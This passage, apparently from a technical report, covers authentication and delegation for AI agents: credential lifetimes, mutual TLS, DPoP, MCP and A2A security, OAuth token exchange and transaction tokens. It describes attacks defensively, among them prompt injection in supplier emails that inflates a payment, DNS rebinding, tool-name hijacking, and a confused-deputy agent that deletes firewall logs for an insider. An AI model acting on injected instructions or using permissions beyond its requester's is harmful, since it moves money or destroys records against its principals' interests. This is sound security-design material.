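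### Expiry or revocation

A company that discovers a stolen certificate can wait for it to expire or revoke it explicitly by telling every service to stop accepting it. Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. SPIRE's defaults are one hour for a certificate, five minutes for a JWT token and 24 hours for the server's own signing key. If the server stops issuing certificates to the invoice agent, the last one expires within an hour, even at a service that wasn't notified of the theft.

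The lifetimes of "short-lived" credentials vary widely, though. Defakto's *JWT-SVID Customization* allows token lifetimes from one hour to 168 hours (a week), and even the shortest is 12 times SPIRE's default. NIST advises matching a credential's lifetime to the agent's. Otherwise, an agent that finishes its work in three minutes could leave behind a one-hour certificate that is valid for another 57 minutes.

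The company can check the agent again when its certificate is due for renewal. If that check covers the model, it can detect that the model has been swapped. Until the renewal, the old certificate still works, which may be why the coalition recommends validating an agent's identity and attributes at every critical operation.

Renewing credentials puts a modest signing load on the server. If *N* agents each renew once per credential lifetime of *L* seconds, the server handles *N*/*L* requests per second on average. For 10,000 agents, that is about 3 per second with one-hour certificates and 33 with five-minute tokens. By default, SPIRE accepts up to 500 signing requests of each type per second from one network address.

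Restarting many machines at once is harder because SPIRE lets only one machine per second identify itself from each IP address. If 1,000 machines restart behind a load balancer that makes them appear to share one address, the last one waits almost 17 minutes. An administrator who knows about the limit can avoid this by configuring the load balancer to pass on the real addresses.

The bigger drawback is that the issuing system has to stay available. Encryption Consulting, a consultancy, warns that when SPIRE is unavailable, it can't issue credentials and every workload that depends on it starts to fail authentication. Shorter lifetimes leave less time to repair the server before that happens. Kasselman and colleagues write that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials. It does prevent downtime from a forgotten renewal date, but credentials can also expire because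 the server is down.

Explicit revocation works faster but requires more from the services that accept credentials. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that running components subscribe to announcements from a central revocation service and immediately stop accepting any token it revokes. The company has to connect every such component, and each needs a rule for what to do when it can't reach the revocation service. If a component keeps accepting credentials during an outage, it may accept a stolen one, but refusing them all would also block legitimate payments.

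The coalition asks for both short-lived credentials for high-risk agents and revocation when a company retires an agent. Blocking the invoice agent's identifier at the payments service would stop payments there at once, and credential expiry would end the agent's access to any services the company overlooked.

The company also has to delete the registration entry. Otherwise SPIRE will issue a new certificate to the next process that matches the selectors, whatever happened to the old one. An administrator can set an expiry date on the entry, but SPIFFE describes this as a data management feature, not a security feature.

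## How is a credential tied to the connection and the message it comes with?

Once the invoice agent has a certificate and a private key, the payments service still has to link them to a particular request. A thief can copy a certificate or a token, so receiving either one doesn't show who sent it. The agent can prove that it holds the private key in two ways. With mutual TLS, it does so while opening the connection, and the proof covers everything it then sends over that connection. With signed messages, it does so separately for each request, by sending a signature with it.

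### Mutual TLS

In TLS 1.3, the agent and the payments service go through these steps before the agent sends an order:

1. Each side generates a temporary key pair and sends the other its public half and a random value. Both sides can now compute the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper can't work out.
2. The service asks the agent for a certificate. It also sends its own certificate and signs a hash of the handshake, meaning all the messages so far. The agent checks the certificate against its trust anchor and the signature against the certificate's public key.
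3. The agent sends its certificate and signs the handshake in the same way, and the service makes the same two checks.
4. Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared secret. They use these keys to protect every later message and detect any that someone has altered, repeated or reordered.

Ordinary TLS leaves out step 3 and the request for the agent's certificate. In step 3, the agent computes *s* = Sign(private key, Hash(handshake so far)). The handshake contains new random values each time, so a signature recorded from an earlier connection fails on a new one. It also contains the temporary public keys. An impostor between the agent and the payments service has a separate connection to each, with different temporary keys, so it can't pass the agent's signature on to the real service. Checking the signature therefore establishes that the connection speaks for the agent's key, which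 was line 4 of the payment proof.

### Where a gateway ends the connection

Many companies put a gateway in front of their services to spread the load or inspect traffic. The gateway ends the agent's TLS connection, decrypts the order and opens a new connection to the payments service. The service therefore receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's, and line 4 becomes Connection ⇒ GatewayKey. The service's only evidence that the agent sent the order now comes from the gateway.

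The gateway can pass on the agent's name in a header. The payments service then has to rely on the gateway to check the agent's certificate and delete any such header the caller wrote. The service also has to refuse requests that bypass the gateway, because anyone who can reach it directly could write "invoice-agent" in the header. Even with these precautions, someone who controls the gateway can change 3,200 dollars to 8,200 without causing an error on either connection.

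Load balancers, service meshes and protocol translators can break the link in the same way. Kasselman and colleagues add that serverless platforms may hide the caller's identity. A company that runs its own gateway may accept the broken link, but the gateway can then impersonate every agent behind it. Alternatively, the agent can sign something that the gateway forwards.

### Proofs that travel with the message

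*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes how to add a small signed proof to each HTTP request. The agent attaches a proof when it asks the authorization server for a token, and the server ties the token to the public key in that proof. For each later request, the agent signs a new proof containing the HTTP method, the service's address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The payments service verifies the signature, checks that the token belongs to the same key, and compares the other fields with the request.

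The proof doesn't cover the query string, the other headers or the body of the request, which contains the amount. If the gateway changes the amount from 3,200 to 8,200, the proof is still valid. Fett and colleagues left these parts out because HTTP messages are difficult to put into one standard form for signing. They rely on TLS to protect the rest and require HTTPS wherever a program uses DPoP. A DPoP proof also doesn't identify the agent, since any program can generate a key pair.

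A WIMSE proof token is used with a Workload Identity Token, which contains the agent's name and public key. In *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (IETF draft, June 2026), the identity token is meant for application-level protocols and a certificate for transport-level ones. The agent signs a short-lived proof token that contains the intended audience, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token. It can also include hashes of other tokens, such as one describing the transaction. The payments service checks the issuer's signature on the identity token, then uses its public key to check the proof token.

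*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026), which describes this format, was still under revision in August. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the format is currently specified in detail only for HTTP but could also work with message queues such as Kafka. A queue may store the invoice agent's order and deliver it later, so the agent and the payments service may never share a connection.

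HTTP Message Signatures can protect the order itself. The WIMSE version requires the agent to sign the method, the path and query, the identity token and a digest of the body. The payments service recomputes the digest, so it can detect whether the gateway has changed the amount. Signing the path doesn't cover the host name, though. Suppose the company runs a test copy of its payments service that uses the same paths and accepts the same agent keys. If the agent doesn't sign the host name separately, somebody could take an order meant for the test copy and send it to the real service.

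| Method | What the agent signs | What the service checks | What a dishonest gateway could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The handshake | The certificate and the signature on the handshake | Everything, if the connection ends at the gateway |
| DPoP | Method, address, time, unique identifier, token hash | The signature, the token's key, and each field against the request | Body, query string and other headers |
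| WIMSE proof token | Audience, expiry, unique identifier, token hashes | Both signatures, and each field | Whatever the signed fields don't cover, usually including the amount |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Method, path and query, body digest, identity token | Both signatures, and the digest of the body it received | Any headers or host name the agent didn't sign |

None of the three message-level methods hides the order from the gateway. A gateway that reformats a signed body, even for a good reason, invalidates the signature. DPoP is easier to deploy because it doesn't sign the body, but it isn't enough when the company doesn't want to rely on the gateway to leave the amount unchanged.

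### Replay and relay

In a replay, an attacker records a valid request and sends it again to the same service. In a relay, the attacker forwards a request to a service, or over a connection, that the sender didn't intend. For example, a compromised supplier directory might forward the invoice agent's token to the payments service. Mutual TLS resists both attacks as long as the connection runs all the way to the service. A signed message isn't tied to any connection, so it can pass through a gateway, but an attacker can also deliver it.

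The address in a DPoP proof and the audience in a WIMSE proof token defend against relay, because the payments service rejects a proof made for the directory. The service can defend against replay by accepting each proof only for a short time and remembering the identifiers it has already seen. If it receives *r* requests per second and accepts each proof for *w* seconds, it has to store about *r* × *w* identifiers, which is only 3,000 at 50 requests per second and 60 seconds.

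Sharing the list between copies of a service is harder. If ten copies of the payments service run behind one address and each keeps its own list, an attacker could use the same proof once at every copy. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this may make strict single use infeasible.

An attacker who controls the agent can also prepare proofs in advance, since the signer chooses the time written in them. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who generates proofs on a bank computer and takes them to another machine, bypassing the bank's audit controls. The bank's server would then check only that the caller has a proof, even though the key never left the bank.

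The service can prevent this with a nonce, an unpredictable value that the agent has to include in its next proof. This can add a round trip, because the service rejects the first attempt and sends the nonce with its refusal. The service can avoid most of that delay by including the next nonce in each successful reply. Once it has given the agent a nonce, it must reject proofs without one, or an attacker could leave it out.

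### One stolen token, four outcomes

Suppose the invoice agent's payment token is valid for an hour and a thief copies it from a log. If it is a bearer token, the thief can use it from any computer until it expires. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests with a stolen token look legitimate to the service that receives them.

A thief who finds a DPoP-bound token in a log can't use it alone, because each request needs a new proof signed with the agent's private key. But if the log also recorded the proof, and the payments service doesn't keep a list of the proofs it has already accepted, the thief can reuse the token and proof together for a short time. The thief would have to keep the same service address and HTTP method, but could attach a different payment order because the proof doesn't cover the request body.

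*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes a way to tie a token to the agent's certificate instead. The payments service checks that the token matches the certificate on the TLS connection, and the thief can't open a connection with that certificate without its private key. The log contains no reusable proof either, because the agent's signature was valid for only one handshake. If the TLS connection ends at a gateway, the service relies on the gateway to identify the certificate the agent used.

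In the fourth case, the attacker runs code inside the agent's process. Even if a security chip holds the key, that code can use it to create DPoP proofs or open mutual TLS connections, which will pass the payments service's key check.

| What the attacker has | Can the attacker pay from another computer? | When does the access end? |
|---|---|---|
| A bearer token | Yes | When the token expires or the company revokes it |
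| A DPoP-bound token | No, unless the attacker also has a proof the service will accept | When that proof expires |
| A certificate-bound token | No | The attacker never gets access |
| Code running in the agent | Yes, with signatures made on the agent's machine | When the company removes the code, and after any prepared proofs expire |

Proof of possession stops a thief who has only the token, but not an attacker whose code can use the agent's key, because the server can't distinguish that code from the agent. With DPoP, the attacker can send requests from a different machine as long as he can still get proofs from the agent's machine. Fett and colleagues describe another attack, in which the code gets the authorization server to tie a new token to the attacker's own key, so he could use that token after the agent goes offline. If the agent's private key is in an ordinary file that the code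 can read, the attacker can copy the key and needs neither method.

### MCP over a local pipe

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The Agentic AI Foundation calls the revision of 28 July 2026 the latest version. The agent's program contains an MCP client, and each tool provider runs an MCP server. The client and server can communicate over a local pipe or over HTTP, and each channel gets its security from a different source.

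With a local pipe, which MCP calls stdio, the agent's program usually starts the server on the same machine and exchanges text with it directly. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that programs using stdio skip its token procedure and take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

The operating system provides the channel, and MCP has no certificate or signature to check at either end. Lampson and colleagues similarly left traffic between programs on one machine unencrypted. This approach works if the machine is secure and the agent starts the right program. If somebody replaces the file for the payments tool, the agent starts the replacement and gives it the real credentials.

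### MCP over HTTP

Some MCP servers use HTTP while running on an employee's laptop, where a website may be able to reach them. In an attack called DNS rebinding, Alice opens a malicious page, and the attacker then changes the page's domain name to point to Alice's laptop. Her browser sends the page's requests to the local MCP server as though it were the website. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to check the Origin header, in which a browser reports the site that a request came from. It also recommends that local servers accept connections only from their own machine, and that all servers authenticate their callers. The Origin check blocks requests from malicious web pages but doesn't authenticate the caller, because a program other than a browser can leave out the header or put any site's name in it.

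Authorization is optional in MCP. A server that supports authorization over HTTP should follow MCP's OAuth-based procedure, in which the client sends a bearer token with every request and the server checks that the token was issued for that server. The authorization server must use HTTPS and should issue short-lived tokens.

MCP also protects the step before the client gets a token. After Alice approves access, her browser gives the client a one-time code to exchange for a token. When the process starts, the client has to create a secret and send the authorization server a hash of it. The server issues the token only if the client later reveals the matching secret, so somebody who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.

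The token has no such protection, because the MCP procedure doesn't require DPoP, mutual TLS or a signature on the message. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap prioritizes finishing a DPoP specification and getting developers to adopt it. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. They also acknowledge that today's procedure is designed for a person approving access in a browser, although many agents now run in the cloud while their users are away. IETF's *EPOP* (2026) draft proposes key-bound tokens that would also work outside HTTP and lists MCP as one use, but it is an individual proposal rather than an agreed standard.

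### Sessions, handles and retries

The July revision also changed how a server connects one request with the next. Previously, the client and server had to begin with a handshake, and the server could then assign a session ID (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the removal of both. Each request now includes its own protocol details, and the client should also state its name. That name is only an identifier, because nothing in the name field proves it.

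A server that needs to remember something between requests can create a handle, such as "draft-88" for a half-finished payment, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Akamai, which sells security products, analysed the revision before its release and concluded that it removes protocol-level session hijacking but leaves developers to secure the state themselves. The payments tool's developers would therefore have to record who created draft-88 and let only that caller finish it. Without that check, the handle would work like a bearer token, and anyone who obtained it could finish the payment. It would also be poorly protected, because the model normally writes the tool arguments and so has the handle in its context.

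The revision deals more directly with cases where a gateway and a server read the same request differently. Clients must copy the tool's name into a header so that a gateway can apply rules without reading the body. Without a check, a caller could write "read invoice" in the header and "pay invoice" in the body, and the gateway would let the payment through. Any server that processes the body must therefore compare the two and reject a mismatch. A tool provider can also have clients copy parameters into headers, such as an amount in whole dollars, and the same check applies.

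Retries can still cause double payments. If the connection breaks before the server's reply arrives, the client has to resend the call as a new request with a new ID. The server should treat the break as a cancellation, but by then it may already have paid invoice 4711. Replay protection doesn't catch the second request, because it comes from the real agent with a new ID and, under DPoP, a new proof. The payments service therefore has to keep its own record of paid invoices.

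| | What MCP requires | What it recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local pipe | No authentication between the two programs | Credentials from the environment | How the agent verifies the program it starts |
| Authentication over HTTP | An Origin check, and an audience check on any token | Authentication of all connections | Whether to use the OAuth procedure |
| Signing | No signature on requests | Nothing specific in the token procedure | Proof that the caller holds a key |
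| Session binding | No protocol sessions | Server-created handles where a tool needs memory | How a server ties a handle to its caller |

### Agent2Agent and its agent cards

Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent can give tasks to another. Before sending a task, an agent can read the other's agent card, a file published at a standard web address. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the card as listing the provider, the address for requests, the agent's capabilities, and authentication and signature information. A2A runs over HTTP and uses OAuth 2.0 and signed tokens, so the choice between bearer tokens and proof of possession matters for A2A too.

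Suppose the invoice agent needs another agent to convert currencies. It fetches that agent's card, a file that lists the agent's capabilities and the address for requests. If the card is fetched over TLS, the connection identifies the web server that supplied it. If the invoice agent already has a reason to accept the signer's key, a signature on the card can also show who wrote it and that nobody has changed the address. Neither check proves that the other agent converts currencies well, because its provider writes the list of capabilities.

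The card also identifies only the converter, which still has to authenticate the invoice agent when a task arrives. A signature on the card doesn't protect that task or tie later messages to the same caller. The agents need mutual TLS, a key-bound token or signed messages for that.

### What threat analyses have examined

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less established protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. It collects threats from earlier publications, examines each protocol's design and trust assumptions, and identifies twelve protocol-level risks. It then rates the likelihood and impact of each risk during a system's creation, operation and update. The ratings are qualitative, so they are more useful for finding weak points than for estimating how often attacks succeed.

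An agent may connect to several MCP servers at once, and two of them may offer a tool with the same name. In their MCP case study, Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often a call ran on the wrong provider's server under several rules for choosing between the tools. They treat the claim that no mandatory check links a tool to its provider as one that such measurements could disprove.

If the company's payments server and a malicious server both offer a tool called "pay_invoice", the invoice agent's program might send a payment order to the malicious one, even if both connections are encrypted and each server has a valid certificate for its own name. To prevent this, the program has to record which server the company approved for payments and select the connection using that server's identity as well as the tool's name.

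Anbiaee and colleagues cite an analysis of A2A by Habler and colleagues, who used MAESTRO, a method for modelling threats to AI agents. The analysis emphasised weaknesses in agent card handling, task integrity and authentication. Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that A2A still needs formal threat models and empirical tests, so this work doesn't establish how common the weaknesses are in practice.

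### A genuine message can still be harmful

If the invoice agent connects to the right mailbox server over mutual TLS, it can verify that the supplier's email arrived exactly as the mailbox stored it. The email may still give a criminal's bank account or contain a prompt injection. Requiring suppliers to sign their emails would help against impostors, but not against a dishonest supplier or someone who has taken over the supplier's account.

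If the agent copies the criminal's account number into its payment order, it still signs the order with its own key and sends it over a genuine connection. The payments service finds a valid certificate, a valid token and an unaltered message. Whether the money leaves the company now depends on the access rule, particularly on whether it checks the bank account as well as the supplier's name.

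## How is access decided when an agent acts for someone else?

A request from an agent often involves two principals. For example, Alice wants invoice 4711 paid, and the invoice agent sends the order to the payments service. The service's access rules can only use the information it receives about the request. The token may identify the agent, Alice, or both, depending on how the authorization server fills it in.

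### Acting alone, as Alice or for Alice

An agent acts in its own right when it isn't working for anyone in particular, for example when it searches for duplicate invoices every night. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe two ways an agent can act for someone else, such as a user named Alice, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that names only Alice, so a service can't tell the agent from her. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both Alice and the agent.

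Suppose the invoice agent can pay up to 10,000 dollars at a time, because it also works for managers whose limits are higher than Alice's 5,000.

| | In its own right | Impersonating Alice | By delegation from Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject in the token | invoice-agent | alice | alice |
| Actor in the token | None | None | invoice-agent |
| Limits the payments service can apply | The agent's 10,000 | Alice's 5,000 | Both |
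| Log entry | invoice-agent paid 4711 | alice paid 4711 | invoice-agent paid 4711 for alice |

Impersonation with a token is still better than giving the agent Alice's password, because the authorization server can limit the token to one service, a short time or a single use. But either way, the payments log doesn't show whether Alice or the agent made a payment. If the authorization server recorded the agent's request for the token, an investigator has to match that record with the payments log to find out.

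If the agent uses its own token for a payment that Alice requested, her limit no longer affects the decision, and she could have the agent pay 8,200 dollars. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar case with an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. Security engineers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy.

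According to ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users*, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends separating an agent's own permissions from those it uses on behalf of a user. The invoice agent may need both kinds for one task. It could use its own token to check a fraud database that Alice isn't allowed to read, then pay the invoice with a token that names both the agent and Alice.

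### How the agent gets its token

OAuth has a separate procedure for each kind of token. An agent acting on its own behalf can use the client credentials grant, in which it authenticates to the authorization server and receives a token that identifies the agent itself. Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to authenticate with the key or certificate from its identity system instead of a long-lived secret.

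When Alice delegates, they recommend the authorization code grant:

1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, along with the permission it wants.
2. Alice signs in there, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
3. The server sends a one-time code back to the agent through her browser.
4. The agent authenticates to the server with its own key and exchanges the code for an access token.
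5. The agent presents the token to the payments service.

Alice and the agent authenticate separately, in steps 2 and 4, so the authorization server has checked both before it issues the token. The agent's name goes in the token's `client_id` field and Alice's in `sub`, short for subject. Kasselman and colleagues require the payments service to use both when it decides whether to grant access. If the service can't read the token itself, it can get the token's contents from the authorization server and check there whether the token is still active.

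OAuth's `client_id` field may be too coarse for agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the IETF, argues that OAuth has no consistent way to represent delegated actors. In the proposal, `client_id` identifies the registered client, `sub` identifies the person or system giving the authority, and `act.sub` identifies the actor using it. If a company registered one "finance assistant" application and ran both its invoice agent and its travel agent inside it, the two agents would have the same `client_id`, but `act.sub` could distinguish them.

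### Trading one token for another

Alice may reach the invoice agent through a finance portal, which calls the agent and sends it an access token. That token is valid only for the invoice agent, so the agent needs a different one to call the payments service.

Token exchange is the IETF's standard way for an agent to get a token for acting on behalf of a user, here called Alice. The agent sends the authorization server Alice's token (the subject token) and a token about itself (the actor token), and it can name the audience and scope it wants. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. Alice's token can contain a `may_act` field that identifies who may act for her, and the server can check whether the agent matches it. If the checks pass, the server issues the new token.

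| Field | Token from the portal | Token after the exchange | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | alice | alice | For whom the request is made |
| `act` | None | invoice-agent | Who is acting |
| `aud` | invoice-agent | payments | Which service should accept the token |
| `scope` | invoices:handle | payments:create | What the token allows |
| `exp` | 11:00 | 10:05 | When it expires |

The actor token is optional, but Jones and colleagues note that delegation isn't possible without one. The request in their impersonation example contains only a subject token. A developer who omits the actor token may therefore leave the agent out of the payments log without causing an error. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties.

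The agent should also authenticate when it exchanges a token. Jones and colleagues let each authorization server decide whether to require this, but warn that without it, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for other tokens.

### The smallest of three limits

Delegation lets the payments service combine the permissions of both principals. Let *A* be everything Alice may do, *G* everything the agent may do, and *D* everything she has delegated for this task. The agent may do only what appears in all three:

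*P* = *A* ∩ *G* ∩ *D*

When an agent spends money for someone else, the lowest applicable limit applies. If Alice may pay up to 5,000 dollars, the agent may pay up to 10,000, and Alice has delegated 3,200, the agent can spend up to 3,200 dollars for her. Similarly, the agent may take an action or use a supplier only if Alice's permissions, its own permissions and the delegation all allow it. If Alice may issue refunds but the agent may not, the agent can't issue a refund for her.

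Leaving out any of the three sets gives the agent too much power. Without *A*, Alice can use the agent to exceed her own limit, like the insider who had the logs deleted. Without *G*, the company can't restrict the agent more tightly than the employees it works for. Without *D*, a request to pay one $3,200 invoice lets the agent pay any approved supplier up to $5,000.

The payments service can look up the first two limits under the names in the token, but it needs to get the third from the delegation, and that limit is the hardest to get right. Alice asked the agent to pay invoice 4711, and the agent found the amount in an email. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to turn a task described in ordinary language into specific permissions before it requests them, but they don't specify how. If nobody checks the amount, an instruction hidden in the email could make the agent request 5,000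 dollars, and the delegation would no longer lower the limit. The authorization server therefore has to show Alice the amount or compare it with something the agent can't edit, such as the purchase order.

### Two more agents

Suppose the invoice agent passes the payment to a treasury agent, which chooses the bank account to pay from. The treasury agent uses a transfer agent to send the order to the payments service. The supplier accepts two instalments, so the treasury agent delegates authority to pay 1,600 dollars at a time.

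If *P*₀ is what Alice may do, each agent in the chain has this permission:

*P*ₙ = *P*ₙ₋₁ ∩ *G*ₙ ∩ *D*ₙ

Here *G*ₙ is what the agent itself may do and *D*ₙ is what the previous principal delegated to it.

| Agent | Its own limit | Limit delegated to it | Effective limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 10,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Treasury agent | 50,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Transfer agent | 20,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

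The effective limit can never rise, however much authority the later agents have. An attacker who takes over the transfer agent can send payments of up to $1,600. If the agents had passed on Alice's full authority, the limit would be $5,000.

Authority should shrink along the chain because every agent adds another program, and often another set of tools, that an attacker could compromise. In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool that a purchasing agent uses. The agent has broad access to financial systems, so the attacker can change contracts and approve payments.

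A limit per payment doesn't restrict the total, though. The transfer agent could pay 1,600 dollars four times, or the treasury agent could authorize two agents to pay the same 3,200 dollars in parallel. To prevent this, the payments service has to add up everything paid towards invoice 4711 and refuse any payment that would take the total above 3,200 dollars.

Narrow permissions also make ordinary work fail more often. If the bank adds a $15 fee, a limit of exactly $3,200 blocks the payment, and the agent has to ask Alice again. A company can allow a small margin, but an attacker can use it too.

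### What token exchange doesn't enforce

After two more exchanges, the transfer agent's token might look like this, with the times simplified:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "transfer-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "treasury-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
    }
  },
  "aud": "payments",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": "10:03"
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and the most deeply nested is the first that acted for Alice. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only" and forbid services from using them in access decisions. The payments service must therefore ignore the invoice agent's limit of 10,000 and the treasury agent's limit of 50,000. Instead, the authorization server must apply those limits at each exchange and put the result in the new token.

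But the standard doesn't require a new token to be narrower than the old one. It mentions a narrower token as one possibility and leaves the decision to local policy, so an authorization server could follow the standard and still give the transfer agent broader authority than the treasury agent had.

The old token stays valid after the exchange, unless a property such as single use prevents this. If the company later revokes the old token, the new one may still work, because the standard doesn't link the two.

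Another problem is that the sample token doesn't contain the 1,600-dollar limit. An OAuth scope is normally a short label such as `payments:create`. Rich authorization requests, an extension to OAuth, add a structured field called `authorization_details`. The agent could use it to request permission to pay 3,200 dollars to one particular account for invoice 4711, and Alice could approve exactly that. The payments service still has to compare the order with these details.

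### Tokens for a single transaction

A request may pass through several programs after it reaches the payments service. Suppose a gateway receives it, a second program checks the limit, and a third sends the money. If they all pass along the agent's access token, somebody could find the token in a log or crash dump and, as Kasselman and colleagues point out, use it to make a new, larger payment.

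Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose replacing the access token at the entrance. Their text is a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group. The process goes like this:

1. The gateway receives the order and the agent's access token.
2. The gateway authenticates to a transaction token service and sends it the access token and the order's details.
3. The token service signs a new token containing Alice's identifier, the scope, a unique transaction number and the name of the gateway. It should also include the details that must not change, such as the invoice number, amount and bank account.
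4. The gateway sends this token with the order to the next program, which passes it on unchanged.
5. Each program checks the signature, the expiry time and the trust domain.

These tokens should last minutes at most, and the one in the draft's example is valid for six. If someone changes 3,200 to 8,200 between the second program and the third, the third can compare the order with the signed amount and refuse the order. But the draft leaves such checks to the program's developers, so a program that verifies only the signature would miss the change.

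The token service must not issue a scope broader than the original token's, and it must refuse a request if it can't determine the original scope. Plain token exchange has neither rule. Even with these rules, authority doesn't shrink from one program to the next, because every program receives the same token. A program can request a replacement token, which must keep the same subject and transaction number. Its scope may be narrower but not broader.

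To stop replays, the receiving program has to remember the transaction numbers it has accepted, as with DPoP proofs. Tulshibagwale and colleagues also allow a program to start a transaction without a token from the user. It can instead send the token service an unsigned statement that names Alice. This could suit an agent that pays recurring invoices at night, but the only evidence that Alice wants the payment may then be the agent's own claim. The token service has to check which agents may make such claims, and for whom.

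The basic draft identifies the workload that requested the token, which in this example is the gateway, not the invoice agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes using the `act` field alongside `sub` so that the token can also identify the agent. Rich authorization requests could fit into the same format. According to a May message on the OAuth working group mailing list (2026), participants expect the `authorization_details` object to go among the transaction details that can't change.

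### Token passthrough

Suppose an MCP server offers supplier tools and sometimes has to call the payments service to finish a task. The invoice agent sends the server a token with the audience "supplier-tools". The easiest option for the server's developers is to forward the same token to the payments service, a practice called token passthrough. Kasselman and colleagues describe it as an antipattern because it increases the risk of credential theft and helps an attacker move from one system to another.

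The payments service has to reject the forwarded token because its audience isn't "payments". The other checks might not catch the problem, since the authorization server did sign the token, it hasn't expired, and it names the right agent and employee. If the payments service ignored the audience, any service that received a token from the invoice agent could try to use it to make payments, and the log would show the agent as the caller.

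Instead, the tool should exchange the token for one that has "payments" as its audience and the tool as the current actor. The authorization server can then refuse the exchange if the company doesn't want the supplier tools to make payments. If the server approves it, the payments service can log the tool's name.

The audience check is only useful if the audience is narrow. Jones and colleagues let a client request several scopes at several services, and the resulting token would allow every scope at every service. An agent that asks for "read" and "write" at both the mailbox and the payments service is requesting four permissions, including unneeded write access to the mailbox. Either service could also forward the token to the other, and the audience check would pass. The authorization server can refuse such broad requests, but requesting one token per service is safer.

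The audience of a transaction token is, by design, a whole trust domain. Checking the audience prevents the token from being used outside that domain, but it doesn't prevent a token meant for a company's supplier directory from being used at its payments service. The token's scope and transaction details have to restrict its use within the domain.

### Delegation chains that operators can't see

A company also needs to know which agents were involved in a payment. On 30 April 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA 2026) announced guidance it had published with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The six agencies warn that AI agents may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents or follow long delegation chains in ways "not always visible to operators".

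The agencies list this as an accountability risk. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, several agents work together to approve payments and an error occurs. The company struggles to find which component caused it because each agent handled only part of the task and the logs are fragmented. The guidance doesn't estimate how often this happens.

Their remedy is to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges or starting unapproved delegations without expiry timers and "recorded grant chains". Nested `act` fields can provide such a record, but only if every agent makes its own token exchange. A transfer agent that borrows the treasury agent's credentials leaves no entry of its own. If every program logs the same transaction number, an investigator can put the steps together afterwards, even though the token doesn't list them all.

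The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices is unlikely to qualify, even if the company carefully records its delegations.

### Roles, attributes and per-request decisions

The payments service's rule can refer to roles, attributes, or both. A role, such as "invoice agent", is a label with a set of permissions. An attribute is any fact about the principal or the request, such as Alice's limit or the supplier's status. The company must also decide how often to evaluate the rule.

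| Approach | Example | Identity facts it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Invoice agents may create payments | The agent's identifier and its assigned role | Needs many roles when permissions depend on both the agent and the employee |
| Attributes | The amount must be within both limits, and the agent must run the approved model | Both identifiers, both limits and the agent's attested model version | Gives a wrong answer if an attribute is false or out of date |
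| Per-request policy | Check everything again before each payment | The current caller, token and attributes | Blocks payments if the service making the decision is unavailable |

Roles are the easiest to review. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry that ties each agent's identity to its approved roles, regularly comparing it with the agents that are actually running, and refusing any agent or key that isn't listed. But a role alone can't express the smallest of the employee's limit, the agent's limit and the delegated amount. With 20 different employee limits and five kinds of agent, a company that used only roles might need 100 roles, one for each combination. With attributes, it could store 25 limits and write one rule that takes the smaller of the employee's and the agent's limits, then compares it with the delegated amount.

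A policy that is checked on every request can use roles, attributes or both, and has the advantage of using current facts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker can exploit an old decision to allow access. In its example, a customer support agent relies on cached decisions after an attacker has compromised one of the agent's components. The attacker uses account-management functions that should need a fresh check, then moves to agents that handle billing and refunds. The directorate recommends a central service that checks identity and authorization for every request. Kasselman and colleagues allow cached decisions in principle, but not after a notice that the company has revoked access or that the risk has changed.

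### A correct rule with the wrong name

All these rules look up facts under an identifier, so they give wrong answers when the identifier is wrong. For example, if the company's travel agent has a limit of 500 dollars and a director has a limit of 50,000, a rule that looks up the agent's request under the director's identifier will apply the 50,000 dollar limit.

| Fault | Request | Correct limit | Limit the rule calculates |
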